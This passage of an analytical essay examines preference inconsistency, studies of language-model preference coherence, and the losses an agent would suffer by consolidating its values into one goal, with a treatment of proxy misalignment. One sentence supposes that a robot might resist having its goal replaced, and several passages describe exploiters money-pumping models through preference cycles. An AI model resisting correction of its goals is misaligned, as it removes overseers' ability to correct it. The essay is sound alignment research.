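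The time-inconsistent subjects scored $213 higher on average than the consistent ones, and those who violated expected utility theory scored $112 higher than those who didn't. These differences are large, since the best and worst totals were only $1,159 apart. However, the subjects weren't paid these totals. Berg and colleagues calculated them by adding up the average value of every option a subject chose, after discounting later payments by 5% a year.

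This way of scoring rewards patience and a willingness to take risks, but most of the consistent subjects were impatient or cautious. When Berg and colleagues compared the question about today with the one about next year, the most common pattern among consistent subjects was to take the $65 every time. Someone who always does that can hardly lower their score by sometimes waiting instead. However, the best possible score goes to a perfectly consistent person who always picks the option with the highest discounted average value. So although the experiment is good evidence that consistency doesn't guarantee good results, it gives little reason to think that inconsistency causes them.

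Berg and colleagues adjusted for risk-taking, income and other differences between people, and the advantage of the time-inconsistent subjects hardly changed. They didn't adjust for how patient each person was overall, which is the most obvious explanation for the advantage. These subjects also scored about $14 higher on the questions about risk, which is harder to explain because patience shouldn't matter there, but that is a small part of the $213.

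A follow-up with 156 of the subjects is less convincing. They answered the same 72 questions six months later, and Berg and colleagues report that the median subject changed 57.5 answers. People who answered by flipping a coin would have changed about 36, so the count may be wrong.

### A forager with circular choices

A better example of useful inconsistency comes from biology. In *Violations of Transitivity Under Fitness Maximization* (2007), Houston, McNamara and Steer modeled an animal trying to survive the winter. As Arkes and colleagues describe the model, the animal can store up to 40 units of energy and dies if it runs out. Each turn, it uses one unit and may find two units of food. It can look in three patches.

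| Patch | Chance of finding food | Chance of being killed by a predator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

When the animal has between 15 and 38 units in reserve, it is most likely to survive if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. These preferences are circular, like the pizza diner's, and an animal that made them transitive would be more likely to die.

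The reason is that the animal will face the same two patches again on later turns. Ignoring predators, an animal that starts with 15 units and feeds only in C has about a 1 in 14 million chance of starving before its reserves are full. So if C is available, the animal can stay in the safety of A and go to C only when its reserves run low. In B, the same animal would have about a 5% chance of starving. If B is its only alternative to A, waiting until it is hungry is too risky, and it should build up its reserves early. Between B and C, the animal should choose C, which has more food and is no more dangerous.

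One reply is that the animal is consistent after all, because "feed in A" doesn't fully describe what it chooses. It wants to survive, and its chance of surviving depends on its reserves, so the outcome has to include them. This explains why its choices change as it gets hungrier, but it doesn't fully remove the circle, which also appears when reserves are fixed at, say, 20 units. The outcome also has to include which patches will be available later. The forum post *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* argues, about similar findings, that preferring one option when you expect a particular alternative later doesn't mean preferring it in all circumstances. Having 20 units with C nearby is better than having 20 units with only B nearby. With outcomes described this way, the animal is an expected utility maximizer whose utility is its chance of surviving.

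This also makes the animal hard to exploit. To lead it around the circle, a trader would have to keep offering it all three patches. But an animal that expects access to all three has no reason to choose B, since C is better in every way. It would stop preferring B to A, and the circle would disappear.

People can face the same kind of choice. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, a summary of later work by McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, gives the example of a developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose house A would make $30,000 in three months and house B would make $50,000 in six. If these are the only houses, the developer should buy B. But if house C will come on the market in three months and make $40,000 in the next three, the developer should buy A and then C, for a total of $70,000. Adding C reverses the choice between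 A and B, even though the developer's only goal is still to make money.

### How much can better descriptions excuse?

But this reply can excuse almost anything. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, discuss someone who chooses an apple over an orange on Monday and the orange over the apple on Tuesday. This person is consistent if an apple on Monday and an apple on Tuesday are different goods, but if they are the same good, anyone who likes variety is irrational. Berg and Gigerenzer conclude that the consistency axioms are a poor test of whether someone is behaving sensibly. We could even excuse the pizza diner by treating a mushroom slice gained in a trade as a different food from one that was there at the start.

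A more detailed description is convincing only if the added detail matters to something the agent wants. It should also predict what the agent will do in new situations. The explanation of the forager's behavior does both. It predicts that an animal with 20 units in reserve will stop choosing B over A if it learns that C is nearby, and a biologist could check this. The diner's behavior can't be explained this way unless a slice really is worth more to the diner after a few swaps.

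Some inconsistencies that pass this test are still not worth fixing. Berg and Gigerenzer describe a shopper with a long catalog who looks only at the first and last items and takes the better one. If the publisher prints the same items in a different order, the shopper may choose differently. The shopper doesn't care about the order, so this is a real inconsistency, and it sometimes means missing a better item. But reading the whole catalog would take hours. If those hours are worth more than the better item, the shopper should keep the rule. An estimate of ε should subtract the value of the time and effort needed to avoid such mistakes.

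So a cycle in somebody's recorded choices is a reason to look for waste, but it doesn't measure it. The same is true of the hospital's budget. Suppose its transplant patients are young and live another 40 years on average, while its stroke patients are old and live another eight. The fourth million for transplants then buys 80 years of life, while a third million for the stroke ward would buy only 48. If the hospital wants to save as many years as possible, its original budget was already the best one. To find out whether this is its real goal or just an excuse, we could check whether it also pays more to save young patients in its other wards.

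## How inconsistent are today's AI systems, and does it fall as they become more capable?

Researchers study language models' preferences by showing a model two options, recording which one it picks, and repeating this thousands of times with different pairs. The first large study suggested that the biggest models come close to having a single utility function. Later studies used finer comparisons and found much more inconsistency.

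### Fewer cycles in larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which outcome the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options, and used the answers to estimate how likely each model was to choose one outcome over another.

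They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The predicted probability of choosing *x* is 50% when the two averages are equal and approaches 100% as the average for *x* rises further above the other. If the averages are 2 and 1 and each variance is ½, the probability is about 84%. A utility function of this kind described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

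Mazeika and colleagues also picked random sets of three outcomes and checked whether models' preferences among them formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of the sets, because two of the eight possible combinations of pairwise choices are circular. In the largest models the rate was below 1%.

Even a cycle rate below 1% can leave many cycles. A set of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million possible triples, so a rate of 0.1% would mean about 20,000 cycles, and an exploiter needs only a few usable ones.

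Another weakness is that the models only had to say what they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models do the tasks they picked. The models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, between two questions to answer, and between two pieces of professional work. Cycles were again rarer in more capable models.

The models in that study had many preferences. They avoided tedious work, obscene questions and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and they liked well-written questions and topics similar to what they wrote about when left free to choose. More capable models had a stronger aversion to tedium. So the more consistent models look more like an agent that has repaired its inconsistencies than one that has consolidated its goals into one, although they became consistent through their developers' training and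 not by reforming themselves.

### Seven versions of the same outcome

If you would choose a mild recession over some other event, you should also choose an even milder recession over that event. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used this idea to test models on 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. An AI model wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, which gave each one a ladder of seven steps.

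They compared every step with each of 30 other statements, asking 20 times per pair, and recorded how often the model chose the step. For one ladder and one statement, this gives seven percentages, *p*₁ to *p*₇. The curve is monotone if

*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇

A curve is not monotone if the model chooses the fourth step 50% of the time and the fifth step only 45% of the time, even if the rest of the curve rises. Each model produced about 3,000 curves, and nearly all of them would be monotone for a perfectly coherent model. The share was much lower for the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. "Reasoning" in the table means that the model worked through the question in writing before it answered.

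| Model | Monotone curves without reasoning | Monotone curves with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Among the GPT-5.4 models, reasoning helped more than size. The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and Mini beat the largest in both columns. Reasoning helped less reliably in other models. It raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 76.0% to 80.1%, the highest share of any model tested, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid from 79.5% to 70.7%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, got 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than the largest GPT-5.4 model got with it.

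The models could tell which step was better. When Ajayi and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 two steps from the same ladder, it picked the better one at least 99% of the time. Some of the failures are therefore real cycles, in which the model prefers the fifth step to the fourth, the fourth to some statement, and that statement to the fifth.

But the test is strict in that one small dip fails a whole curve. Most dips were small, since a monotone curve could usually be drawn close to the model's answers. It is also lenient, because a completely flat curve passes. A model that chooses world peace over a pay rise of any size isn't making a mistake, but it also has no chance to contradict itself.

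Flat curves may account for part of the best scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, and only 58% of them showed a statistically significant trend with reasoning, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning. Reasoning also lowered this share by 9 to 12 percentage points in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of its apparent benefit may come from flatter curves.

These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles in the earlier studies. Three outcomes picked at random from 500 usually differ a lot in value, while neighboring steps on a ladder differ little. A model can have a good rough ranking and still be unreliable about close calls. An exploiter can choose what to offer, so it would look for close calls, but a model that values two options almost equally may also pay little to swap them.

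### Good investors who react to the wrong things

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models for inconsistencies concerning what an option is worth and how it is presented. The models chose between investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies.

All twelve models did well on the economic content. They always favored an investment that had both a higher return and a lower risk. Buchanan and Foster also looked at sets of three investments where a model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third. Claude 4.5 Haiku also preferred the first to the third in 86% of these sets, and every other model did so in at least 95%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

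They did much worse at ignoring irrelevant features. When both options were the same investment, most of the models picked the same label nearly every time. This is harmless, because either choice leads to the same portfolio. A more serious test added a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two. Someone who makes choices by comparing utilities, with some random noise, should keep the same odds between the original two. (This is a different requirement from the independence axiom, which is about gambles.)

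Buchanan and Foster measured how much a useless third option changed a model's odds of choosing one investment over another. They scored this from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds didn't change. Scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4. Gemma 4's score means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. A change that large could reverse a 2 to 1 preference, but a model that favors one investment by 1,000 to 1 will still choose it.

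Larger models were often more sensitive to the third option. GPT-4o scored 0.30 and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.59, where a lower score means more sensitivity. The larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 also scored lower than the smaller ones. One reason may be that larger models often have stronger preferences, which leaves more room for the odds to change. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, reacted about four times as strongly as Llama 3.1 8B to differences between investments. That doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower score, because its preferences were no stronger than GPT-4o mini's. None of the twelve models could reason before answering, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning would help.

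### Prices that don't add up

A model can rank everything consistently and still give inconsistent prices. Suppose it estimates that a traveler would pay at most $200 for one hotel room and $260 for another. The rooms cost $150 and $180, so the traveler would gain $50 from the first and $80 from the second. Raising the second room's price by $30 should therefore leave the traveler with no preference between them. If the model estimates that it would take a $70 increase, that answer is inconsistent with its earlier estimates, even though both rank the second room higher at the original prices.

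Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. They then looked for the dollar values that best explained all the answers, assuming only that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. For five models, no set of values fit the answers in any of the nine groups of questions. The sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, failed in only four groups, probably because its answers varied so much that a contradiction was harder to prove.

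The typical misfit was 1.6 to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9% for hotels. The hotel questions involved only three rooms, so this difference may not hold for hotels in general. The three proprietary models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, had the smallest misfits for apartments and hotels. This is some evidence that more capable models have smaller inconsistencies, but even these three were off by nearly a fifth of the price for hotels.

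The two kinds of question led to opposite choices in one of 48 comparisons for GPT-5.5 and in six for Claude Opus 4.8. The models were estimating what a described person would pay, not stating their own preferences. If such a model shopped for that person, the person would bear the loss from its inconsistency.

### Several rankings in one model

Many of these studies treat a model's contradictions as random noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with seven open-weight models. In one task, the model had to choose which of two people a runaway car would hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. Contradictions like this were too large and too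 frequent for noise around a single ranking to explain.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each internally consistent. The model's overall preferences can then be circular, just as the votes of a three-member board can be circular even when each member's preferences are consistent. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. If models work this way, someone could sell an option to a model while it is using one ranking and buy it back more cheaply while it is using another.

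But more than one ranking doesn't have to mean more than one set of values. The models also contradicted themselves about which of two cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The best description of Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about half-lives used the equivalent of about four and a half rankings, though only one ranking is correct. Models' inconsistency about whom to save could likewise come partly from confusion, which changing their values wouldn't fix.

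### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied a different kind of inconsistency. They gave models the same task many times and measured what share of the error came from variation between attempts. They call this share error-incoherence.

The calculation splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. Suppose a jar holds 100 beans, and three models each make two guesses at the number.

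| Guesses | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 98 and 102 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The last model guesses far better than the others, but it has the highest possible error-incoherence. A model's error-incoherence can therefore rise even as the model becomes more reliable, if its bias shrinks faster than its variance.

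Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on the questions that models reasoned about for longer. These questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

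Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all kinds of questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As they made these models larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

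Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in all except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced it more. With o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, as statistical theory predicts.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that very capable AI is more likely to cause accidents through unpredictable behavior than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. However, error-incoherence measures scatter in performance, not conflict between values. The pizza diner's preferences are circular but never change, so the diner's answers have no variance. A single-goal optimizer that carries out its plans erratically could have very high error-incoherence. Consolidation wouldn't reduce that scatter, though averaging several attempts might. Losses from this kind of scatter therefore don't belong in ε.

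### Old models and longer tasks

Other models have since overtaken all those tested in these studies. Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini date from 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, which did best in the ladder test, dates from early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a human expert about 12 hours, though the plausible range for that task length was 5 to 66 hours.

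The best models have kept improving since then. In November 2026, the research organization METR published new tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. In METR's earlier results, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete had doubled every four months. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that METR's figures in hours could be off by a factor of about two, but the speed of the increase is reliable.

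If one serious mistake ruins a task and mistakes are equally likely in every hour of work, a model that completes one-hour tasks half the time would complete a 12-hour task about once in 4,000 attempts. To complete 12-hour tasks half the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, it would have to make such mistakes about 12 times less often, or notice and fix them. So models that can complete longer tasks must be much steadier in absolute terms. Their error-incoherence could still be high, since it depends on what causes the remaining failures.

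The longer tasks reveal less about conflicting values, because each comes with a goal and a way to check the result. METR also tried tasks that need more judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Weighing values against each other is probably more like these tasks than like programming.

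The best-supported conclusion is that more capable models contradict themselves less about options that differ a lot. There is no good evidence that inconsistency over close calls or irrelevant features falls steadily with model size, although reasoning often seems to help with close calls. An agent that fixed only its own most harmful inconsistencies might end up in a similar state. But these models reached that state through training, so they are weak evidence about what an AI would do if it could rewrite its own values.

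### What would it cost the model?

None of these studies measured how much a model loses by being inconsistent. The number of cycles doesn't measure that loss, and a 19% misfit in hotel prices doesn't mean that anyone loses 19% of their money.

To measure how much a model loses by being inconsistent, researchers could assign it a list of tasks and 1,000 credits, and let it spend credits to swap one task for another. It could use any leftover credits to buy time for the kinds of tasks it prefers. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues have shown that models make fairly stable choices between tasks that they then have to perform.

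A trader with a copy of the model would search for profitable cycles of swaps and then offer those swaps to the original. The trader would have to describe every task truthfully, so that lies couldn't add to the loss. The researchers would count only the credits the model spent on swaps that returned it to tasks it had already given up. A program that always follows one fixed ranking would lose nothing this way, because it would never spend credits to return to a task it ranks lower.

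To separate conflicting values from random variation, the researchers could repeat the experiment, putting each offer to the model 50 times and using the majority answer. This would remove most of the random variation, so any remaining loss would come from stable cycles. They could also give the model a record of its earlier trades, to see whether it learns to refuse bad offers as quickly as people did in the betting experiments. Running both versions on weak and strong models would show whether the losses fall with capability. They may not, even if cycles become rarer, because the trader needs to find only the most profitable ones.

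The result would still need converting into a yearly rate. Suppose the model loses 60 of its 1,000 credits over 200 offers. If an agent in ordinary use gets 200 such offers a year and trades with everything it owns, its ε is 6%. If it trades with only a tenth of what it owns, its ε is 0.6%.

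## What would the agent lose by pursuing a single goal?

An agent that became a single-goal optimizer would no longer lose resources to conflicts between its goals, but it would also stop devoting resources to the other things it now cares about, unless they helped with the goal it kept.

### The argument against consolidating

There is a simple argument that intelligent systems won't turn themselves into single-goal optimizers. Nobody knows how to write a sophisticated mind by hand and put a fixed goal in it. Such minds come from a search, like evolution or the training of a neural network, and a search tends to produce many separate wants, each strongest in the situations where it used to be useful. A lawyer may care most about winning when she is in court and about being kind when she is at home. An agent like this would destroy most of its values by giving itself one fixed goal, so it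 has a strong reason not to.

The claim about what a search produces fits humans and the language models that had many preferences about their tasks, but these are a small sample of possible minds. The claim that the agent would refuse to become a single-goal optimizer is convincing only if the new goal is narrow, as with the pill that left only music.

The agent may never get to decide whether to pursue a single goal. If some parts of its mind work together toward one purpose while the rest get in each other's way, the cooperating parts will get more done and may gradually gain control of the whole. But to do so they would have to keep cooperating in most of the situations the agent meets, and they may not. For example, curiosity and caution work well together in a laboratory, where being careful is how you find things out, but they conflict at the mouth of a cave, where curiosity favors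 going in and caution favors staying out.

An agent can consolidate its values in small steps. Many people who would never give up all their values but one would happily get rid of a craving for cigarettes, because it interferes with things they care about more. Each such change removes a conflict, and an agent that kept making them could end up with very few values without ever agreeing to that outcome. Whether it would accept each change depends on how much the agent would lose by it.

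### Losing one preference

An agent can lose something even by changing very little. In Bales's example, an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A designs a successor that instead prefers A to C. Whenever the successor has C, it will pay to swap it for A, even though the original AI prefers C.

Whether the successor or the original AI loses more depends on who they trade with. Suppose the successor has 100 units of C and pays $1 for each swap. It spends $100, ends up with 100 units of A, and stops. The original AI could lose much more, because a trader could take it around the cycle repeatedly. But if the original AI only ever meets a trader offering A in exchange for C, it will refuse every offer and lose nothing.

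This assumes that the original AI cares about what happens even when it happens to someone else. If it cared only about its own possessions, it wouldn't mind what its successor bought. Bales suggests that an agent would probably lose more than it gained by becoming fully immune to money pumps, including this one. This successor has given up only one of three preferences, while a single-goal optimizer gives up nearly everything.

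### How large is the loss?

Suppose an agent has *n* goals that matter equally, and *R* units of resources to spend on them. Spending *r* units on a goal produces this much value:

*r*^(1−γ)

Here γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, measures how quickly the returns diminish. If γ is 0, value is proportional to spending. If γ is 0.5, value is the square root of spending, so the agent has to spend four times as much on a goal to get twice the value.

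When returns diminish, the best plan is to spend the same amount on every goal, since the next unit always adds most to the goal that has received least. Each goal then gets *R*/*n* units, and the total value is

*n* · (*R*/*n*)^(1−γ) = *n*^γ · *R*^(1−γ)

If the agent puts everything into one goal instead, the total is just *R*^(1−γ). Dividing this by the value of the equal split gives the fraction that the agent keeps:

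*n*^(−γ)

For example, an agent with $100 million, five goals and a γ of 0.5 could spend $20 million on each goal, for a value of √20, or about 4.5, per goal and 22.4 in total. If it spent all $100 million on one goal, the value would be √100, or 10, which is about 45% of that total.

This figure makes the loss look smaller than it is. Imagine that the agent had kept all five goals but lost $80 million. It could still spend $4 million on each, for a value of 2 per goal and 10 in total, exactly what it gets by consolidating. So judged by its original values, consolidating is as bad as losing 80% of its money. In general, it is as bad as being left with a fraction *n*^(−γ/(1−γ)) of the original resources. With five goals, this gives:

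| γ | Value kept after consolidating | Resources that would give the same value if split equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 0.00005% |

As γ approaches 1, the share of value kept approaches 20%, but the equivalent loss of resources approaches 100%. At γ = 1 the formula for value no longer works, and economists use the logarithm of spending instead, so each doubling of spending adds the same value. The logarithm falls without limit as spending approaches zero, so an agent with logarithmic value loses more by abandoning a goal completely than it could gain by spending any amount on another. This reasonably describes goals the agent can't do without, like staying alive, but it is too extreme for most others, like stamp collecting, which someone can give up without suffering an infinite loss.

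The company's five divisions fought over $100 million, and each came out only $4 million ahead after paying for lobbying, so the fighting wasted 80% of the money. If γ is 0.5, five divisions with $4 million each still produce as much value as one division with $100 million, so the company would gain nothing by closing four divisions to stop the fighting. An agent that loses a few percent a year to incoherence would take decades to lose that large a share.

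### Which assumptions matter most?

An agent's goals rarely matter equally. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of goal *i*, so that spending *r*ᵢ on it is worth *w*ᵢ · *r*ᵢ^(1−γ). In the best split, one more unit of spending adds the same value wherever it goes, so each goal gets resources in proportion to *w*ᵢ^(1/γ). If a goal's share of the resources in that split is *s*, an agent that consolidates around it keeps

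*s*^γ

of the value. With *n* equal goals, *s* is 1/*n*, which gives the earlier formula again.

If γ is 0.5, an agent that already spends 90% of its resources on one goal keeps 95% of the value by consolidating around that goal, but an agent that consolidates around a goal that was getting 4% keeps only 20%. An agent that chose its new goal deliberately would pick the one that already gets the most resources, but if an accident early in reflection led it to adopt some odd preference instead, the loss could be far greater.

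Unequal weights also matter when returns don't diminish at all (γ = 0). The agent should then already be spending everything on its most important goal, so it loses nothing by consolidating around that goal. If it consolidates around a goal that matters half as much, it loses half the value.

The result also depends heavily on γ, which nobody has measured for most agents. The two-ward hospital shows how one might estimate it. Its best budget gave two thirds of the money to strokes, and spending everything on strokes saved only 77% as many lives. Solving (2/3)^γ = 0.77 gives a γ of about 0.64, though the fit is rough because the hospital's actual returns don't follow the formula exactly. An agent could estimate γ from its own budget in the same way, as long as it knows what its last dollar achieves in each place.

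The formula also leaves out that pursuing one goal often helps another. An agent that cares only about science still has to keep its scientists fed and healthy, so if it used to value their welfare, it loses less than the formula implies. Other people may also pay for what the agent neglects. A donor who stops giving to the opera does little harm if a thousand others still give.

### When neglect turns into harm

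In the formula, the worst that can happen to a goal is that it gets nothing. But an optimizer may also use up things the agent already has. If an agent used to value a forest and now wants only paper, it will stop looking after the forest and also cut it down to make paper.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a similar situation, in which a human gives a robot an incomplete list of what the human values. The same mathematics applies if we think of the human as the agent before consolidation and the robot as the agent afterward. The state of the world has several attributes, and the human wants more of each, but resources are limited, so they can't all be high at once. The robot's goal depends on only some of these attributes.

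They first prove that if the robot's efforts settle into a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible level. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal. That would increase the robot's score, so its efforts had not yet settled.

The lowest possible level of the human's utility may be tolerable, but the main theorem gives conditions under which that utility is certain to end up below any given level.

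- For any level of utility, the set of states that are possible and at least that good must be compact. Loosely, this means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.
- At least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough.

If both conditions hold, it doesn't matter how the robot optimizes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that values satisfy the compactness condition if the utility gained per unit of resources falls toward zero as an attribute increases, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and raising any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources. The falling gains are the same diminishing returns that γ measures, so an agent whose returns diminish quickly is most at risk from both neglect and harm.

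Some neglected attributes can fall much lower in value than others. In the square-root example, a goal can't be worth less than zero, so the agent never loses more than 55% of the value. With logarithmic value, there is no lower limit. A hobby is like the square-root example, because the worst that can happen is that you stop, but relations with a powerful neighbor can get much worse than having no relations.

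Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a company that ranks content for its users. The company cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, but it includes only revenue and quality in the ranking system's goal. The company benefits at first, but the gains level off and its total utility eventually falls below where it started. The same happens with any other pair of the four attributes. An agent that adopted a single goal might similarly be pleased with the early results, if it still had its old values to judge them by.

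Much of the harm comes from never changing the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the human can keep gaining by regularly giving the robot a new goal made up of the attributes that matter most at the time. This requires that the robot doesn't waste resources, that it changes the world slowly compared with how often the human steps in, and that some attributes still matter more than others. But a robot might resist having its goal replaced, and a single-goal optimizer has no reason to return to the values it gave up.

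### How small a difference is enough?

Leaving a value out entirely is a large change, and in everyday life people more often replace a value with something close to it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of measuring test scores when we care about education and counting steps when we care about health. Neth also criticizes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for covering only goals that omit something, since a simplified goal could still depend on everything that matters.

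Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) took up this criticism in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In part of their work, the new goal depends on all the same attributes as the original values and always favors more of each, but may trade them off at different rates. If the possible amounts of the attributes are limited, then for any state where increasing any attribute would require reducing another, some goal of this kind would lead an optimizer there, however bad the state is by the original values.

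One example is an AI that buys ingredients for a restaurant and cooks the meals. It cares about both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. Depending on how it weighs the two, its best plan may still be to serve as many cheap meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

This doesn't show that a slight change of values is enough to cause a disaster, because the new goal may have to weigh things very differently from the old one to reach the worst states. Cross and colleagues point out that they have proved only that such goals exist, not that they are likely.

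When the change in weights is small, the loss can be tiny. Suppose an agent has five equal goals and values the resources spent on each logarithmically. If it comes to care slightly more about one goal, and spends 24% of its resources there and 19% on each of the others, the result is as bad by its old values as losing about 0.5% of its resources. If it spends 96% on one goal and 1% on each of the others, the result is as bad as losing 88%. The loss becomes infinite only when some goal gets nothing. An agent that had to favor one goal would therefore do much better to keep spending a little on the others than to abandon them.

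Two sets of values that lead to almost the same behavior today may lead to very different behavior in an agent with much more power. For example, someone who wants to maximize total happiness and someone who wants to maximize average happiness would both fund a cure for malaria. But if each could design a whole civilization, the first might fill it with an enormous number of mildly happy people and the second with a few ecstatic ones. Each would think the other's civilization had lost most of the value it could have had.

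How much the agent would lose depends on the kind of values involved. A goal that is easy to satisfy, such as building one cathedral, may leave plenty of resources for other things, while a goal that can always absorb more, such as building as many cathedrals as possible, leaves none. An agent may also have rules about how it acts, such as never breaking a promise, which could protect other people even if its goal has gone wrong. A single-goal optimizer follows such rules only when doing so serves its goal.

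A small error can also do a lot of damage if it turns a means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with two sets of rewards that differ at only one state, which is useful only as a step toward something better. If the altered set gives that state even a small value of its own, an agent that maximizes its average reward may stay there forever. An agent looking for a single goal is particularly at risk of this error, because money and influence help with nearly everything it wants and so may look like a good summary of its values. If it chose money as its goal, it would keep saving and never buy the things it originally wanted the money for.

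### Why a mind might accept some loss

A mind might still accept some of this loss if it wants simpler values. Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* describes how a mind can come to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Such a mind has to balance simplicity against keeping its existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism. The clearest example is utilitarianism, where people who start with ordinary moral intuitions come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. They get clear answers where their intuitions gave none, but they must also accept conclusions that most people find terrible. Ngo thinks this is why utilitarianism appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

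People often look for principles behind their moral views, but rarely behind their taste in food. Ngo therefore warns against assuming that AIs will simplify their values as much as humans simplify their morality. An AI that wanted only to fill the universe with some tiny molecular shape would have taken simplicity to an extreme, and its earlier self would have found that goal alien and undesirable. If the earlier self was even roughly as conservative as a human, it would have hesitated to adopt the goal. Ngo expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than we are, because human brains have tighter limits on size and data and so need simplicity more. This is speculative, but the outcome seems to depend on how conservative the agent is and how much it needs simplicity.

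The formula shows how strong the wish for simplicity would have to be. With five equal goals and a γ of 0.5, the agent would have to value simplicity enough to give up 55% of everything else it values. But suppose it drops one goal at a time, and judges each step only by the goals it still has:

| Step | Value lost, by the goals held just before the step |
|---|---|
| From five goals to four | 11% |
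| From four to three | 13% |
| From three to two | 18% |
| From two to one | 29% |

An agent willing to give up 30% at each step would end up with a single goal, even though it would have refused to make that change all at once. This is the strongest argument that small edits could add up to consolidation. An agent that looks ahead could see where the steps lead and refuse the first one, but one that considers only the next step might not notice until it had lost the values that would have led it to object.

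Ngo describes another way for a value to disappear. If a mind that wants simplicity has combined all but one of its values into a single broad one, the value left over accounts for much of the remaining complexity, so the mind has more reason to drop it. For example, someone who has come to see honesty, fairness and kindness as forms of concern for welfare may find it hard to justify a fondness for old buildings.

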